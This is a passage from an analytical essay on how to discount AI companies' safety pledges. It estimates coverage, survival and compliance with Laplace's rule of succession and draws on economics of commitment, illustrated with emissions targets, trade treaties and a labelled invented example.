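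Firms faced almost no penalty for missing a target. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted the failure in their own reports. The researchers found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. Yet firms had gained better coverage and higher ratings when they first announced their targets. This gave them an incentive to overpromise, which critics also see in Anthropic's case.

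Firms with ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than others, which is some evidence that bold promises are not bound to collapse. In countries that require firms to report on the environment, fewer firms met their targets, because more of the targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that these firms may have been under more pressure to succeed, which made dropping a target less damaging than missing it. California's and the European Union's rules on safety frameworks could give AI companies a similar reason to drop pledges. Targets disappeared less often in countries with more press freedom, and among firms that received more media coverage on greenhouse gas issues.

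More recent figures are mixed. Jones (2026) found in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, but warned that many of these targets are at risk. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) reports that rollbacks of company and government net-zero targets "remain the exception" despite a political backlash. Many of those targets aren't due until 2050, so keeping one in 2025 took little effort, as does keeping an AI pledge that hasn't yet stopped a company from doing anything.

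The comparison works best for AI pledges with a number and a date, such as xAI's promise to update its framework within three months. The firms in the emissions study all had targets with a number and a date, and they reported their progress to a common database, so they were probably easier to hold to their promises than most AI companies are. That would make 60.8% too optimistic as a guide to AI pledges. Many firms could also meet an emissions target through gradual savings that cut their energy bills, and the pandemic reduced some firms' emissions in 2020 without any effort by them.

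The comparison with emissions targets is weakest for promises to stop. A firm that narrowly misses its emissions target has still done most of the good it promised, whereas a developer that trains a dangerous model without the required safeguards can't claim to have partly kept its promise. A developer that stops may also expect a rival to overtake it within months as a result, which a firm that cuts its emissions usually doesn't.

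## How much to discount a hedged pledge

A reader can estimate how reliable a pledge is by multiplying three probabilities: that it covers the case the reader cares about, that it is still in force when first tested, and that the company then follows it. Most hedges lower only one of the three, so a hedged pledge can be more reliable than a flat ban. The estimate is rough because few pledges have been tested, but making it shows which part of a pledge is weakest.

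### Three chances multiplied

Estimating the discount starts with a specific case, such as a company that wants to sell police a tool for identifying people in crowds. Coverage is the chance that the pledge, as the company would probably read it, forbids the sale. Scope limits, weak verbs, exception clauses and competitor clauses all reduce coverage.

Survival is the chance that a pledge covering the case is still in force when the company has to decide. End dates, until-clauses and revision clauses affect this chance. If a company deletes a ban on Monday and does the forbidden thing on Tuesday, the pledge did not survive, even though the company never broke it.

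Compliance is the chance that the company obeys a pledge that covers the case and is still in force. The full estimate is:

chance that the pledge constrains the company = coverage × survival × compliance

The multiplication follows a principle in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). When one event depends on another, the chance of both is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Each factor after the first therefore assumes that the pledge has met the earlier conditions.

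This matters because some companies edit a rule before acting against it, while others leave the rule in place and ignore it. Companies that edit first have few pledges still in place when tested, but they obey nearly all of those. A general compliance score, like the ones for the White House commitments, would be the wrong number for the third factor because it includes many promises that no company had a strong reason to break.

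Multiplying many probabilities together also shrinks the result quickly. Laplace imagined a story that passes through twenty witnesses, each 90% reliable, and calculated that it would have less than a one in eight chance of being true. A reader who splits a pledge into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance will conclude that the pledge is nearly worthless, mostly because there are so many steps. Three steps are enough, and it is sensible to compare the product with how often similar pledges have held.

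The estimate covers only how much the pledge adds to what the company would have done anyway, so a low estimate doesn't mean the company will behave badly. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents.

### Estimating survival from a few cases

Suppose a company has faced one test of a pledge and the pledge was still in force. Simple counting gives a survival rate of 100%, which is far too confident. Laplace's rule of succession is more cautious. If a pledge survived k of n tests, the chance that it survives the next is:

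(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of survival with no tests, 2/3 after one survival in one test, and 1/3 after one failure in one test. Laplace derived it by treating every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, then giving more weight to the rates that best fitted the results. He stated it for unbroken runs, but the same reasoning covers records that include failures.

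Eight of the pledges compared in the previous section either faced a first test or disappeared as one approached. Five were still in force when the test came:

- Google's AI principles
- Anthropic's evaluation deadline
- Anthropic's limits on Pentagon work
- xAI's limit on dishonesty
- OpenAI's rule on Critical models

Five of the eight pledges survived. OpenAI had to rewrite its military ban to do the work it wanted, and Anthropic dropped its promises to define ASL-4 and to pause. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives an estimated (5 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 60%, chance that a pledge survives. The companies at least largely followed three of the five surviving pledges, which gives a (3 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 57%, chance that a company follows a pledge that survives. If the pledge certainly covers the case, multiplying the two gives about a 34% chance that it survives and the company follows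 it.

That is a starting point for a pledge a reader knows nothing else about. With only eight cases, the estimate is imprecise. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true survival rate is between about 35% and 83%. The cases are also unusually famous, so they may not be typical.

The rule also assumes that the cases are alike. Laplace warned that if someone changes the coin before each throw, earlier throws don't help predict the next one. Tests of different pledges at different companies are somewhat more related than that, but a reader should still give more weight to the same company's record on a similar promise.

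### Why a yearly rate misleads

Counting years instead of tests can overstate a pledge's chance of lasting. Microsoft's ban on selling facial recognition to US police has lasted six years, so counting years under the rule gives it a 7/8 chance of lasting another year. But the ban has faced no known test, so counting tests gives 1/2, the rule's result when there is no evidence.

Both figures are correct, but the first applies to an ordinary year and the second to a year in which keeping the ban becomes expensive. Someone who relies on the ban needs the second figure.

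A constant yearly rate hides this difference. For example, 100 pledges might each go through four quiet years and then a test in the fifth, with companies dropping none in the quiet years and half in the test year. That makes 50 dropped pledges in 500 pledge-years, or 10% a year. A reader who applied that rate to the test year would expect 90 pledges to survive it, but only 50 do. At the same rate, 59 pledges would survive all five years, which is close enough to the actual 50 that the mistake is easy to miss.

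Real revisions also vary in the share of commitments they weaken. In Zhu's data, xAI weakened one of 42 commitments when it revised a draft after ten days, a far smaller share than Anthropic weakened in version 3.0 of its RSP. The average across all revisions doesn't describe either of these.

Laplace made a similar point when he calculated the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow from about 5,000 years of sunrises. He added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident than the calculation implies. But understanding why a pledge has lasted is often a reason to be less confident in it. If it lasted because nobody wanted to break it, its age is weak evidence that it will survive once somebody wants to.

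### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company makes a medical AI model and would like to train it on patients' records. It has published two pledges:

- A flat ban on its website: "We never train our models on patients' records." The company can edit the page whenever it likes.
- A hedged limit in a signed contract with a group of hospitals: the company will not train on their records "except to correct a fault that endangers patients". Changing the clause requires the hospitals' consent.

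A rival releases a better model, and the company now wants to train on the records to catch up. The flat ban very probably covers this, so its coverage is 90%. The contract's coverage is only 60%, because the company might describe the training as correcting a fault.

The ban has an estimated 40% chance of surviving, because the company could delete it from its website in an afternoon. The contract clause has an estimated 80% chance, because the hospitals want it to last. While each pledge is in force, the estimated chance that the company complies is 80% for the ban and 90% for the contract, since the hospitals could sue.

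In 100 hypothetical versions of this situation, the flat ban covers the training in 90. It is still in force in 36 of those 90, and the company obeys it in about 29 of those 36. The same calculation for the contract gives 43.

| | Flat ban on a web page | Hedged limit in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 29% | 43% |
| Coverage 20 points lower | 22% | 29% |
| Survival 20 points lower | 14% | 32% |
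| Compliance 20 points lower | 22% | 34% |

A 20-point cut lowers the estimate most when it applies to the lowest factor, so that factor is the one to investigate first. For the ban, it is survival. If a reader learned that the company had never removed a promise from its website, and raised survival from 40% to 60%, the ban's estimate would equal the contract's. For the contract, the lowest factor is coverage, and cutting it from 60% to 40% would reduce the contract's estimate to the ban's starting estimate.

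Without its exception, the contract in the example would have 90% coverage and an estimate of 65%, so the exception lowers the pledge's value by a third. That is a serious discount, but moving an identical flat ban from the web page to the contract would more than double its value, from 29% to 65%.

The contract's advantage over the ban depends on the hospitals keeping the clause. If the company offered them a large discount to drop it, and the clause's chance of surviving fell to 30%, the contract's estimate would be 16%, well below the ban's.

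### Why sincere promises weaken

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks right when someone makes it but wrong when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic account, includes the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people believed the government would refuse to pay for dams, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

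The government in this story makes the best available decision at every step. But a policy also works through what people expect, and those expectations have already had their effect by the time the government has to act. This problem can arise even when policymakers aren't short-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott stress that they don't have to be "stupid or evil" either.

An AI company can likewise gain recruits and goodwill from a promise well before the promise forbids anything valuable. By then it has already had most of the benefit, and breaking the promise can't undo that. Its leaders may have been sincere at the start and still conclude that keeping the promise is now a mistake. This is the main reason to expect companies to revise their promises around the time when keeping them first means giving up something valuable.

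Companies have some reason to keep their pledges, because people will be less likely to believe a company's next pledge if it has dropped an earlier one. How much this deters a company depends on whether people remember the earlier pledge.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's rewrite, Habryka argued that whether Anthropic would pause depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since they would otherwise change the policy. If a company can edit a pledge alone, the chance that the pledge survives is close to the chance that its leaders will still agree with it when it applies.

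Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules simple, so that everyone can see a departure, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested that Congress could set rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. An AI company could similarly promise to wait a year after announcing any weakening of its framework before putting it into effect. But a year is a long time in AI, and the delay would also hold up sensible corrections. A shorter delay that applied only to changes that weaken the framework would avoid some of this problem.

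### Why firm words add little

Companies know much more than outsiders about how long they would keep a pledge under pressure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of situation, in which a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender can credibly say only which broad range the truth lies in. The closer their interests, the more informative the message can be.

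Suppose a company's willingness to keep a costly pledge could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company always wants the public to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. If the public believed exact figures, a company at 50 would say 60, so the public can't take exact figures at face value. It can learn at most whether the company is above or below 30. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public would learn nothing from its words.

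Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender faces no penalty if it is false. When a pledge is cheap talk, a reader learns little more from "never" than from "we take this seriously", since a company that didn't mean it could write either. This is a reason not to give a flat ban much extra credit for sounding firm.

A pledge is some evidence of a company's intentions, because breaking it can bring lawsuits, fines or bad headlines. The evidence is stronger when a false promise would hurt the company more. A contract clause that the other side can enforce is better evidence than the same sentence in a blog post, and a specific ban is somewhat better evidence than a vague one, because outsiders can catch the company breaking it.

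### When an exception makes a pledge stronger

An exception clause makes a pledge cover less, but it can also help the pledge last, because a company under pressure can use the exception instead of abandoning the whole pledge. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) makes this argument about trade treaties. Governments sign them without knowing how hard their industries will later push for protection. A severe enough shock can lead a government to leave the agreement for good, unless an escape clause lets it suspend its obligations for a while, accept a penalty and return.

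In their model, a government keeps to the treaty when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, it pays the penalty and uses the clause. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the treaty achieves little. If it is too large, no government uses the clause, and the treaty collapses at the first severe shock.

They found some support for this in the record of GATT, the main postwar trade agreement. Countries that used its escape clause had to compensate the exporters they harmed or face retaliation, and they used it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. Countries also imposed duties on imports they said were unfairly cheap, which cost them less, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

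This comparison helps explain why Anthropic amended its old pause commitment instead of using the exception, which came with duties that an amendment did not. Even an exception with carefully chosen duties can't protect a pledge if the company has an easier way out, so an exception should make a reader think the pledge is more likely to last only when using it is easier than rewriting the document.

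The theory also fits treaties better than corporate promises. A government that uses an escape clause without compensating its trading partners can expect them to retaliate, but they tolerate occasional use because they may need the clause themselves later. The public owes a company no similar obligation that it could suspend in return.

### Objections to discounting

Discounting hedged pledges could punish candour. Suppose two companies would both abandon a pledge in the same emergencies, but only one says so in writing. If readers discount only that company's pledge, they encourage companies to write unconditional bans and delete them later. Readers can avoid this by applying the method to both pledges. The hedged pledge scores lower on coverage because it exempts those emergencies. The unhedged one should score lower on survival by about as much, because the company would have to delete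 or ignore it in those emergencies, so the two estimates should come out about the same.

People are often harsher on companies that promise more. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the Anthropic rewrite complained that the AI safety community was punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than it punished OpenAI for never taking safety seriously. That may or may not be fair to OpenAI, but the general complaint is reasonable. A company that makes no promise has a coverage of zero, and it should not look more reliable than one that made a hedged promise and kept most of it. Readers can also admire a company for admitting its limits without relying on it more than those limits allow.

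Another objection is that a pledge can be useful long before its first test, even if the company can revise it. Karnofsky, for example, thinks the RSP made Anthropic's models harder to misuse. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the work depended heavily on cooperation between teams. Some had to build filters into the live product and keep them inexpensive to run, others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and someone had to decide who deserved an exemption. The policy could bring them together without being unbreakable, because falling short of it would still have been embarrassing.

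A pledge with only a 30% chance of stopping a company at the critical moment may still be worth having, because it may influence hundreds of smaller decisions before then. Staff can cite it in a meeting, and outsiders learn what the company thinks safety requires. But Karnofsky reports that the urgency faded when the company turned to the next safety level, whose goals seemed "daunting and abstract". Revisable pledges seem to motivate people best when they think they can meet them, and they may not think that about the pledges that matter most in a crisis.

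The most serious objection is that general distrust could destroy the incentive to keep any pledge, because a company gains nothing by keeping its pledges if outsiders assume that every company will break them. Yudkowsky came close to assuming this after the rewrite, when he said he could recall only one exception to the pattern of AI companies reneging on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". OpenAI's decision six months later to hold back its largest planned training run is at least a partial counterexample.

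The discount should change with the evidence. Under Laplace's rule, each tested pledge that a company keeps raises the estimated chance that it will keep the next one, and each failure lowers it. A company can therefore earn trust by keeping a promise when doing so is against its interests, which it can't do if readers have already decided to give its pledges no weight. Mowshowitz argues that anger at broken commitments is what enforces them. That works only if people are noticeably less angry at companies that keep theirs.

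### Questions to put to a new pledge

These questions are in rough order of how much the answers should move an estimate.

1. Does the pledge forbid the exact thing that worries you, and who decides whether it does? If it clearly doesn't, the estimate is zero and the other answers don't matter. If the company alone interprets a vague condition, coverage should rarely be above a half.
2. Who can change the pledge, and will they still want it when it becomes expensive? A clause that needs the consent of someone it protects deserves much higher survival than a page the company can edit alone. Consent from a customer who would like the clause gone adds almost nothing.
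3. What did the company do the last time this pledge, or one like it, got in its way? A single real test should move survival or compliance by about 15 points in either direction when there is little other evidence. Years without a test should move them very little.
4. Who would notice a breach, and what could they do about it? This mainly affects compliance. A promise about what a company sells in public is easier to check than one about how it trains a model or what a government customer does with it.
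5. If there is an exception, what does it cost the company to use it, and would it be cheaper to amend the pledge? An exception with a real price can add to survival some of what it takes from coverage.
6. How firm is the wording? "Never" deserves a few points more than "we do not currently", because deleting it is more embarrassing. By this stage most of what the wording can reveal is already in the answers about coverage and survival, and counting it again would discount the hedge twice.
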